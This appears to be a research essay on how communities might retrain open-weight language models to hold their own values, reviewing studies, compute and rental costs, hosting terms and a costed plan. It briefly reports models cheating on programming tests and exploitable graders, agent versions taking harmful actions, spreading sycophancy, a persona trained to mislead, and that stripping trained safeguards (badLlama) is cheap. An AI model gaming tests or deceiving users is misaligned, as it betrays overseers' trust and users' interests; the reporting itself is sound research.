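Maiya and colleagues describe the change as one of manner more than content. Asked where to buy steroids, the retrained Llama models replied in casual, sarcastic or caring tones, but all refused, as the original did. Most of the 150 traits also concern manner. The misaligned persona is the clearest exception. After Llama was trained on a constitution that encouraged misleading answers, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67% to 54%. The method can evidently change what a model tells people, though the researchers did not test whether the loving or flourishing models would give different advice about a dispute with a neighbour.

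Maiya and colleagues tested the general ability of the three value-related personas on five benchmarks and reported notable losses only for the misaligned one. But their results also show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, fell from 55% to 48% with the flourishing persona and 47% with the loving one. Qwen gained about 10 points on another benchmark, WinoGrande. Both changes are well outside the margin of error. A community that valued honesty would want to know why the TruthfulQA score fell.

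The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may bias the results. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of which traits the models had adopted, so it might have scored a quirk it had passed on in training as a success. No people rated the answers, and the researchers wrote all the constitutions themselves, so the study does not address the fifth test.

### From conversation to tasks

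Values learned in one setting can spread to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned models on a character in one subject area and then asked them about others, including health, careers and car maintenance. A model trained to be sycophantic was also sycophantic in the other areas, and one trained to make things up did so there with confidence. Malicious traits carried over more weakly. This spread could help a retrained model pass the second test, but it could also make the model fail the fourth, because a trait that spreads to the intended cases may also affect conduct that the community wanted to leave alone.

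Explanations of a value seem to carry over to new cases better than rules or demonstrations do, according to several studies cited in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). This may be because "I am risk-averse" describes a whole character, while "whenever X happens, I do Y" applies to one situation. The amount of data also mattered. A Gemma model improved only after more than about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of character training, so a community that tried a smaller dataset might wrongly conclude that the method does not work.

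The evidence on tasks is less encouraging. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave character training to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. The model learned the preferences in its constitution and kept its abilities. It also cheated less on short tasks whose prompts revealed a grading method it could exploit, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". But on Impossible-SWEbench, a test of cheating in programming work, it cheated about as often as before. When tested as agents, two versions that had learned their preferences as rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and a version that had learned the values behind the preferences did so about as often as the original. A retrained model can therefore express the intended values in conversation without acting on them in its work, so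 anyone who plans to give it real tasks needs to test it on tasks.

### Why new values may not last

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues proposed that models have a kind of elasticity. They argued that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than post-training.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store, so compression measures how well the model fits a dataset. Suppose a model is trained on a large pretraining dataset, then on a small post-training dataset, and then briefly on something else. Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, the researchers prove that the last step worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to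 that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the post-training dataset, the model loses its fit to the post-training data on the order of a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one more.

They supported the theory with two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained an earlier copy to imitate a later one and the later copy to imitate the earlier. Training the later copy to imitate the earlier one was easier in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly (a training error of 0.1719 against 0.1721). In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews were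 the most positive at first, but they lost that positivity fastest and ended up more negative than the rest. The effect was stronger in larger models (the range tested was 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

The film reviews alone cannot show whether something is pulling a model back towards its pretraining, because training on negative reviews would make it negative either way. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer evidence from harmless data in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They found that even ordinary fine-tuning for new tasks weakened conduct instilled by earlier safety training. Some training examples did much more of the damage than others and moved the model closer to its pretrained state, and choosing examples carefully preserved more of the earlier conduct. The researchers describe their evidence about the underlying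 mechanism as preliminary.

Both studies concern the third test, and they add a pressure that Maiya and colleagues did not apply, namely further training. A model may keep its character when a user tells it to drop it, but gradually lose that character when someone fine-tunes the model to do bookkeeping. The religious community would therefore have to repeat its tests after each round of further training. Removing a restraint that a developer trained into a model also generally takes fewer resources than instilling new values, so versions with their safeguards removed, such as badLlama, are poor evidence that outsiders can retrain a model's values.

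### Training a model on survey answers

A community that wants a model to reflect its values might train it on surveys of what people say they believe. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested this approach in *Aligned but Flattened*, using the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes. They fine-tuned six models, each with 4 to 9 billion weights, on answers from 14 countries. They then told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a female teacher in China, and compared its answers with those of real respondents outside the training set.

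For a question whose n options form a scale, the similarity of two answers a and b is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

so that neighbouring options count as nearly the same. For other questions, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it is imitating. The diversity score is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

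Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it reduced diversity. Before training, diversity was between 17.5 and 31.2, already below the human figure of 37.9, and it fell below 11 in every fine-tuned model. On average, people chose 3.6 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models chose between 1.1 and 1.7. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents answered "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time, regardless of whom they were imitating.

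A model can become more aligned with a group while its answers become less diverse. If 60% of the group answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, a model that reproduces this split will agree with a randomly chosen member 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers yes will agree 60% of the time. People with uncommon views lose out. For one Nigerian persona, alignment in the Qwen models fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training meant to improve it.

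A community that trains a model only for itself has no need to imitate 14 countries, and it may want the model to take one clear position. If its members have debated the question and settled on trying reconciliation first, a model that always gives that answer has passed the fifth test. But if they disagree, for instance about whether a victim of violence should also try to reconcile before going to the police, a model trained on their answers may adopt the majority's, and a rising alignment score would not show this. Zhang and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and multiple-choice answers, so other methods might preserve more disagreement.

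*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) found a different side effect. The study compared three models' answers with survey data for 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. It then used LoRA to correct each model's answers for the five groups it represented worst. With fewer than 1,200 training pairs, this reduced the overall mismatch of Bielik-11B, a Polish model, by 16.8%. However, the groups it represented worst were American before the correction and all elderly Chinese afterwards. None of the models represented its home country best. Qwen3-4B, from China, did worse on Chinese groups than any model did on any other country, so a community cannot assume that a locally built model already shares its outlook.

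### Changing conduct without changing the weights

There are ways to shift a model's values that leave its weights alone. One is activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Dang and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two options, one for each end of a scale such as traditional to secular, and recorded the activations for each option. The average difference between the two gives a direction, v. While the model runs, they replace the activations h at a few layers with

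h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way.

In three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, this method shifted choices on dilemmas that the researchers had held back for testing. Combining it with a detailed prompt brought the models closer to survey averages for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. But the values did not move separately. For every unit of movement on the targeted scale, the model moved 0.72 to 0.81 units on a second scale, which runs from concern with survival to self-expression. The two scales are also correlated in human populations, so this may reflect how values really go together. It would still frustrate a community that wanted a model to be more religious and no less tolerant. There was also some loss of ability, with the Gemma model's accuracy on a general knowledge test falling from 61% to 53% in the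 worst case.

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, used soft prompts instead. A soft prompt is a short series of learned numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the input. The researchers scored a small population of candidate prompts and combined the best, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. They tried to match four models to the profiles of four countries on a survey developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The soft prompt brought the model closer to the country's profile in 15 of the 16 combinations. However, the search had used the same questions, so this does not show that the change in values extends to new cases. On the World Values Survey, which the search had not used, a prompt containing written examples came closer than the soft prompt in 9 of the 16 combinations. Most of the models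 kept their knowledge of the cultures.

Maiya and colleagues compared steering with retraining. Steering kept Llama and Gemma in character fairly well when prompts told them to drop the character, but it worked poorly on Qwen. Steered models also produced exaggerated and sometimes incoherent text, and a judge model rated the retrained models' responses as more coherent in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

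Neither method is value retraining in the sense used here, because anyone who copies the weights without the added numbers gets the old values back. This may hardly matter to a community that runs its own model for its members, since it can add the numbers to every conversation. Adding them requires access to the model's internal calculations, which hosted services do not usually provide. Published weights can therefore help people change a model's values even if they never retrain it.

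### What remains untested

The studies that try to change or match particular values differ in which of the five tests they cover.

| Study | By default | New cases | Under pressure | Abilities and other conduct | The community's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Yes | New questions, same topics | No | Abilities | No |
| Maiya and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mostly for manner | Prompts and earlier replies | Abilities | No |
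| Zhang and colleagues | No, the prompt sets a persona | New respondents, same topics | No | No | Comparison with survey answers |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | No, the prompt sets a persona | Groups outside the training data | No | Effects on other groups | Comparison with survey answers |
| Dang and colleagues | Only with steering | New dilemmas | No | Abilities and a second set of values | Comparison with national averages |
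| Masoud and colleagues | Only with the soft prompt | A second survey | No | Cultural knowledge | Comparison with national averages |

None of these researchers asked a community which values it wanted and then checked whether the model had them. A survey average is a weak substitute because it describes what people believe, and they may want a model to act on something else. Someone who never attends religious services might still want a school's model to treat religion with respect.

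All the models that these researchers trained or steered are also small. Most have between 3 and 12 billion weights, and the strongest open models are many times larger. The results could change with size in either direction. Ji and colleagues found that, among small models, rebound grew with size and pretraining. If that trend continues, new values would be harder to keep in a large model. But a more capable model might also interpret a constitution better and apply it to more cases. One finding has some support at the larger scale. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Engels and others that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini models. That report concerns safety training by Google, which had far more data and computing power than a community would have.

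## The computing power that retraining takes

A community may want to retrain a model far larger than those in the experiments above. To do so, it needs to meet the resource threshold, which is the minimum computing power, data, skill and checking needed for value retraining to succeed. Computing power is the easiest of these to estimate, because the number of calculations in a training run can be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of text.

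### Counting the operations

Engineers commonly use this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations (additions and multiplications). N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses to process a single token. D is the number of training tokens, counted each time the model sees them.

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how each weight should change, which takes about four operations per weight. The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates distant words to each other, so it is too low for very long documents.

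Retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words of English, would take about 40 minutes on one H100, an Nvidia chip that data centres rent out for AI work. The amount of text is an assumption, since nobody has established how much a change of values needs. It is ten times the amount at which a Gemma model began to improve in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. If all the parameters are active, the run takes 6 × 8 billion × 20 million operations, or about 10¹⁸. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the estimate assumes 40% of that speed.

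*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a practical figure that roughly agrees. A LoRA run on a model of this size processes about 14 million tokens an hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1.30 an hour. At that rate, 20 million tokens would take under an hour and a half and cost less than $2. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out such chips, and so has a reason to make renting look cheap.

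Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is far larger. According to the company's *Inkling* (2026), it has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts". *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that each expert layer contains 256 small networks, or experts. The model picks six of them for each token, along with two more that it always uses.

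Retraining Inkling on the same 20 million tokens takes 6 × 41 billion × 20 million operations, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, which is about 3.4 hours on one H100. Inkling has 122 times as many weights as the smaller model, but retraining it takes only about five times as many operations.

The amount of computing depends on the training method. LoRA needs roughly 4 × N × D operations, because it doesn't compute changes for the frozen weights. This fits Huynh's report that a LoRA run by Hugging Face engineers matched full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computing. DPO needs about a third more than the basic formula, because it also runs the starting model to compare probabilities.

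Methods in which the model writes its own answers during training need even more computing power, but they may protect its abilities. In one example on the website of *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab's paid fine-tuning service, researchers at MIT taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. With standard supervised fine-tuning, its average score on six tests of earlier abilities fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. When the model instead learned from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations, the score was 65.4%. The training run that uses the least computing power may therefore not meet the requirement that a retrained model keep its abilities.

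### Memory is the harder limit

One H100 could not do Inkling's 3.4 hours of work, because the model doesn't fit in its memory. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so Inkling's weights take up about 1.95 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of these GPUs to hold the weights, even before training began. The model uses only 41 billion weights for one token, but it may need different experts for the next, so all 975 billion have to be available.

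Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
- 2 bytes for the gradient, a number that indicates which way to change the weight;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small changes do not disappear in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual training program keeps.

For Inkling this comes to 15.6 terabytes of memory, eight times as much as the weights alone and enough to fill 195 GPUs. Those GPUs could do the arithmetic for a 20-million-token run in about a minute, so loading the model would probably take longer than training it. The GPUs also have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections, so a community could not simply pool its members' home computers.

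The run therefore costs more than the operations alone. Amazon rents out machines with eight H100s for $47.76 an hour, paid in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Full fine-tuning of Inkling would need 25 of these machines, at about $1,200 an hour. If a team spent a day getting its software to work on them, it would pay almost $29,000 in rent, even though the training itself takes only a minute.

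LoRA removes most of this memory requirement because only the added weights need gradients and running averages. If those weights come to 1% of the model, they take up about 0.16 terabytes at 16 bytes each. The whole run then fits into 2.1 terabytes, or 27 GPUs, and four of Amazon's machines would hold it for $191 an hour. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the memory needed falls from 128 gigabytes to about 17, which fits easily on a single H100. All these figures leave out the working memory for the text being processed, which grows with the number and length of examples handled at once.

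Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, Inkling's weights take up about half a terabyte, and LoRA can train its additions on top of them. Hugging Face says that running the four-bit version takes 600 gigabytes of memory, which fits on eight H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory. At the same precision, the 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 4 gigabytes, which would fit on many gaming computers.

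Compression lowers a model's quality, and it doesn't make a model as large as Inkling small enough for home use. Hugging Face describes a version compressed to about one bit per weight, and says in one place that this reduces the size by 95% and in another by 86%. This version keeps only about 74% of the original's accuracy, and an 86% reduction would still leave about 270 gigabytes.

Whether LoRA is enough to change a model's values depends partly on the amount of training data. Huynh cites research by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the added weights cover every layer and can hold the information in the training data. Adding 1% to an 8-billion-parameter model gives 80 million new weights, four for every token in the assumed run, which is probably enough to hold that information. Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it has an interest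 in the result, but Huynh says engineers at Hugging Face reproduced it. The finding does not extend to the very large datasets that deeper retraining requires.

### Deeper changes

A community that wants a model to learn its language and literature, as well as a set of attitudes, can use continued pretraining, which resumes the model's original training on text the community has chosen. A substantial run might use 100 billion tokens, or about a million books, far more than most communities have written. The community would probably have to repeat some of the post-training afterwards, because long training on raw text can weaken the model's habits as an assistant.

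The elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues suggests a reason to use continued pretraining, since it predicts that what a model learns from more data lasts longer. Inkling's developer pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, about two million times as many as in the assumed run. That would fall to 450 times as many if the retraining used 100 billion tokens. Nobody has tested whether this makes new values last longer in a model of Inkling's size. The ratio also matters under European rules, which use computing power to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

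The last step is to pretrain a new model. By the formula, Inkling's pretraining took 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Renting one H100 costs about $2 to $12 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article for the GPU marketplace Akash that was updated in November. Most offers fall between $2 and $7, and one estimate of the median is $3.39. The table uses this median and assumes that the GPUs run at 40% of their top speed. The last column shows how many 80-gigabyte GPUs are needed to hold the run, excluding working memory.

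| Step | Operations | H100-hours | Rental cost | GPUs to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-changing run, 20 million tokens, 8-billion-parameter model | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 | $2 | 2, or 1 with LoRA |
| Value-changing run, 20 million tokens, Inkling | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 | $12 | 195, or 27 with LoRA |
| Continued pretraining, 100 billion tokens, 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 3,300 | $11,000 | 2 |
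| Continued pretraining, 100 billion tokens, Inkling | 2.5 × 10²² | 17,000 | $58,000 | 195 |
| Inkling's pretraining, 45 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 million | $26 million | 195 |

At $2 an hour the costs would be about 40% lower, and at $7 they would roughly double. These costs cover only one successful run and exclude failed attempts, idle machines, data and staff. The deeper steps would also be very slow on the smallest number of GPUs. Two H100s would take ten weeks to complete the continued pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter model, and 195 would take more than four years to pretrain Inkling.

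The $26 million is a figure for comparison. The company's actual bill would also include experiments and post-training, and would depend on the hardware it used. Someone with that much money also couldn't simply repeat the work with different values in mind, because the company hasn't described its training data in detail. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the documentation, which says little more than that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

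Even a community that can pay for the GPUs may not be able to get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, that GPUs for immediate rental had sold out, and that existing customers were keeping theirs. A large AI company can reserve capacity a year ahead, but a community that wants 32 connected GPUs for one afternoon can only rent what is left.

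### Renting a fine-tuning service

Tinker lets a customer avoid the memory problem. The customer supplies the data and a training program, and Thinking Machines Lab runs the GPUs. Each customer trains only the added LoRA weights, called an adapter, so many customers can share one copy of a large model. Huynh says the service's economics depend on this sharing. Customers pay for the tokens they process and aren't charged for the time they spend fixing mistakes in their own programs.

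Huynh lists the prices that took effect on 17 July 2026, when training rates rose by about 10% for most models and the rates for generating text by about 50%. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model costs $0.44 per million tokens, so the assumed run would cost $8.80. Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen3.5-397B, three of the largest models on offer, cost between $4.84 and $6.60 per million, or $97 to $132 for the run. The list doesn't include Inkling, which came out three days after Huynh's article, but its training price is probably of the same order. New customers receive $150 in credit. In one published tutorial, training the Qwen3 model on 7,244 examples four times over used about $25 of that credit, including failed attempts.

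For small models, renting a GPU directly is cheaper than using Tinker, and Huynh's employer would like customers to do so. Huynh concedes that Tinker is the better choice for the largest models, because customers would otherwise have to connect many machines and recover from their failures. Tinker does not offer full fine-tuning or continued pretraining.

Thinking Machines Lab states that Tinker customers can download any checkpoint, or saved version, of a model they have trained. According to Huynh, they get either a standard adapter file or a complete model with the changes merged in, and both work on other companies' machines. This puts Tinker between the hosted fine-tuning discussed earlier and published weights, because the company controls the training but the customer can usually take the altered weights away.

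The contract gives customers less security than the company's usual practice does. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (January 2026) allow the company to remove models, raise prices with immediate effect, and suspend or end a customer's access without notice. Customers who lose access normally have 30 days to download their work, but not if the company ended the agreement because they broke its rules. The company may also refuse downloads of its own models unless it has agreed otherwise in writing.

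That reservation had a practical effect on 5 November, when Thinking Machines Lab made a new model available for fine-tuning but kept the weights closed until outside testers had finished their safety checks, which it expected to take about a week (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could not download their retrained versions until the company published the original. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it releases models in stages because publication is irreversible. If the checks had gone badly, a community that had retrained the model that week might never have received its version.

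Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also restricts what people do with Inkling after they download it, and it covers both the weights and any modified version. It does not forbid retraining the model towards different values. Most of the uses it bans are ones few communities would want, such as fraud, making weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. Users may not remove the model's safeguards to do any of these things.

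Some other bans could restrict a community's choice of values. The company forbids spreading demonstrably false information likely to cause public harm, including false claims about public health or scientific consensus. A group that rejects vaccination might want a model that makes such claims. The company also forbids unlicensed legal advice, so a religious community whose model tells members how to settle a boundary dispute would have to be careful about how specific its advice is. The company may change the policy at any time, and anyone who continues to use the weights accepts the new version.

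Willison describes Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't list banned uses, so someone who downloaded the weights might argue that the licence permits what the policy forbids. That argument would help a Tinker customer less, because the company can close the account.

### Running the model afterwards

Running a retrained Inkling on dedicated machines costs much more than retraining it, because the machines must hold the model in memory for as long as people use it. Even the four-bit version needs eight H200s. Eight H100s, which are generally cheaper, cost about $238,000 to run for a year at the median price, compared with $12 for the operations that changed the model's values.

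Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, is easier to run. Hugging Face offers it on eight somewhat cheaper GPUs for $22 an hour and charges nothing while the model is switched off. That comes to $193,000 a year if it runs continuously, or $46,000 a year if it runs 40 hours a week.

Sharing greatly reduces these costs. LLM Reference's *Tinker* (2026), a price comparison checked on 23 November, lists Tinker's cheapest model at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and Inkling at $1.87 and $4.68. Suppose 200 people each ask ten questions a day, with an average of 500 tokens per question and 1,500 per answer, including the model's reasoning. If Tinker charged the same for retrained versions, a year's use would cost about $5,800 with Inkling and about $600 with the cheapest model.

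But sharing makes the community depend on a host again. Cloudflare, which offers access to Inkling through Tinker, described the connection in July as suitable for low-traffic testing and internal use. This might be enough for a congregation, but not for a public service. Other hosts may not accept a customer's adapter, or may stop offering the model it was trained for. According to Doubleword's *Inkling*, the company shut the model down on 30 October, three and a half months after its release, and recommends Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement. An adapter trained for Inkling is useless on Nemotron because it consists of changes to Inkling's weights.

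A community in this position would still have its adapter and could still download Inkling. Nobody could take away its authority over the model's values, but to use that authority, the community would have to find another host or pay for its own machines.

### Repeating the work

Anyone who retrained Inkling soon had reason to repeat the work on a newer model. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the smaller model performs comparably at a quarter of the size. Inkling 2 Small followed in November and scored far higher than either on an index of general ability. Inkling 2 Mini, a model for laptops, was released fifteen days later.

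A community that repeated the 20-million-token run on all four models would need about six H100-hours, costing $21 at the median price. Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens would cost about $106,000 for the four. With light retraining, the cost of computing is no reason to keep an old model, but people would still have to spend time testing every new version.

Users of a fine-tuning service can retrain a model there only until the service retires it. By June 2026 Tinker had retired all the models it launched with in October 2025, including Meta's Llama 3 family. Anyone who had trained an adapter for one of those models could still use and improve it, but only outside Tinker.

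### Several thresholds

There is no single amount of computing power that value retraining requires. The amount depends on how deep the change goes, how large the model is, and whether the community wants to hold and run the result itself:

- Light retraining of a small model costs a few dollars on one rented GPU. Many individuals could afford it.
- Light retraining of one of the largest open models costs around $100 through a service. A congregation or a school could pay for this, and for a year's shared use. Few could pay for dedicated machines.
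- Continued pretraining costs roughly $10,000 to $60,000 for each attempt. A university department, a company or a regional government could find the money, but a failed attempt would hurt.
- Pretraining a model like Inkling costs tens of millions of dollars, which limits it to large companies, states and very well-funded institutions.

These levels are so far apart that the comparison hardly depends on the assumed 20 million tokens. If a lasting change of values took a hundred times as much text, the operations for Inkling would still cost about $1,200, or up to $13,000 at the highest of Tinker's rates for the three large models.

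Critics who say that few people have the computing power to retrain a model's values are therefore wrong about light retraining but right about the deeper kinds. They also have a point about large models, though not for the reason they usually give. Most communities can afford to change such a model but not to run it on their own machines. The argument for release depended on recipients needing no further cooperation from the developer. A recipient who can afford to run the model only on a shared service needs a host's continuing cooperation instead. However, hosts compete with one another, while a developer that keeps its weights private is the only source of that model.

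### Small personal models

A small enough model avoids the problem of hosting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters that takes up about 20 gigabytes. The company's researchers ran it offline on a plane, using a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. People can customise it on Tinker, so someone could rent GPUs to train the model and then run it at home.

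*Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) makes a broader case for small, personalized models. Raffel, a computer scientist, worries that AI companies will collect the pay that would have gone to the workers they replace. Raffel argues that running open models locally would give users more control and spread out the demand for electricity, which data centres concentrate in a few places.

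Raffel concedes that local models would not protect anyone's job, since an employer could use one as easily as a hosted model. Raffel therefore proposes that each person train a model on their own writing, tastes and preferences. An employer who wanted the "Colin model" would then have to work with Colin Raffel. Raffel acknowledges that this only works if nobody can steal the model. The employer would also have to value Raffel's style enough to pay for it.

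Personal models would spread authority over values more widely than the argument about jobs requires. Each person would hold their own copy and could give it values that their neighbours rejected. But a model trained on one person's preferences may only learn to agree with that person, which is different from training a model on a decision that a community has debated. Someone might also reasonably want a model that holds them to standards they often fail to meet.

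The main objection is that small models are weaker. Inkling 2 Mini completed 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test, while the much larger Inkling 2 Small completed 72.1%. Thinking Machines Lab says that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters, so a small model has to look up many facts that a large one has learned. Raffel accepts that open models lag behind closed ones, but expects small models to be good enough for most work soon. Raffel cites a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that runs on a laptop and scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one index of ability.

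Training can also make a small model better than a large one at a particular task. The search company Exa used Tinker to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web. The model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 50.0% to 83.9%, above the 77.4% of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. Exa reported this result itself, and a program could check the answers. Values have to guide a model in situations that nobody foresaw, so success at one task is weak evidence that a small model could apply values well in such situations.

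Running a model at home also poses practical difficulties. Raffel lists the choices users face, including which models fit the machine, which compressed version to use and which software to run it with. Users of small models also still depend on large companies to pretrain them. Raffel notes that the best open models come from wealthy companies, many of them Chinese, and worries that these companies will publish less as costs rise.

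For some values, a small model's weaknesses may not matter much. The religious community could probably train one to suggest talking to the neighbour before sending a lawyer's letter, since this takes little knowledge. It would be harder to train the model to recognise when the neighbour is too dangerous to approach. The published tests of small models measure programming, searching and factual knowledge, so they give little indication of how well a retrained model would recognise that danger.

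## The data, skill and checking that retraining takes

Anyone who can rent the computing power for light retraining still has to decide what the model should value, turn that into training examples, run the training properly and check whether it worked. For example, suppose the religious community that favours reconciliation over lawsuits has 5,000 members and wants a model that reflects its ethics.

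### A plan for 5,000 people

The community might go through six steps. The hours are guesses at what a careful but modest effort would take.

1. Agree on the values. A lottery selects 50 members, who meet for four days of six hours each. They settle questions on which members disagree, such as whether a victim of violence should try to reconcile before going to the police.
2. Write the values down. Five of the 50 spend 20 hours each drafting about ten principles and a set of worked cases.
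3. Make training examples. A teacher model, whose outputs serve as training data for another model, receives the principles and writes 5,000 answers to everyday questions. A member spends two minutes checking each answer.
4. Train. A specialist spends 40 hours preparing the data and carrying out ten training runs through a service such as Tinker.
5. Test. Members who did not work on the training data write 300 new dilemmas, at 15 minutes each. Three members compare the old and new models' answers to each dilemma, at three minutes per comparison, without knowing which model wrote which. The specialist spends 40 hours on tests that members cannot do.
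6. Correct. The community goes through two rounds of changes, each of which takes 40 hours of members' time and 20 of the specialist's.

The table values members' time at $20 an hour and the specialist's at $150, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each training run costs at most $132, the highest of the Tinker prices worked out above. The teacher's answers cost about $45 in total at Tinker's price for Inkling, if each takes 1,500 tokens to write and needs 1,000 tokens of instructions.

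| Step | Members' hours | Specialist's hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1,200 | 0 | $24,000 |
| Write down | 100 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Make examples | 167 | 0 | $3,400 |
| Train | 0 | 40 | $7,300 |
| Test | 120 | 40 | $8,400 |
| Correct | 80 | 40 | $7,600 |
| Total | 1,667 | 120 | $52,700 |

If members volunteer, the community pays about $19,400, or $4 per member, and each member gives an average of 20 minutes. Computing makes up less than 3% of the total. Hiring the specialist costs the most, and reaching agreement takes the most time. A community with a settled body of teaching could shorten the first step, while one divided about the police might need twice as long.

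Members may even disagree about whether they want such a model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate how important various qualities in a language model were to them, from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factual accuracy averaged 86 to 89. Alignment with the person's values averaged 54, and the answers ranged widely.

The same people also wrote their own instructions for how an AI model should behave. Common themes were factuality, professionalism and harmlessness, which hardly distinguish one community from another. The preferences people stated in the survey also correlated only weakly with how they later rated actual answers. So the plan includes worked cases as well as principles. A member who supports "reconciliation first" in general may change their mind after reading what the model would tell a frightened tenant.

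Constitutional AI is a method of training a model on written principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), researchers who developed it compared detailed lists of principles with a single instruction to do roughly what is good for humanity. The single instruction worked quite well, but specific principles gave better control over the behavior they addressed. Vague principles have another disadvantage for the community, because a teacher model asked for "good" answers has to rely on whatever its developer taught it about goodness.

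### What human comparisons cost

In this plan, a model writes the examples and members check them. If members wrote all 5,000 answers themselves, at 20 minutes each, the writing alone would take as many hours as all the work the plan gives them.

Comparing answers is much quicker than writing them. Members could choose the best of several answers, and the specialist could train the model on their choices with preference optimisation. Two public datasets give an idea of the scale and the cost.

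Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey and then talked with language models, choosing some topics because they were important to them and others because they were controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

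*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset in which people chose the best of four answers. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which would help a community see why its members disagree.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | Born in 75 countries | United States, Italy, France, Brazil, India |
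| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |
| Estimated pay per comparison | £0.58 | $1.40 to $4.50 |
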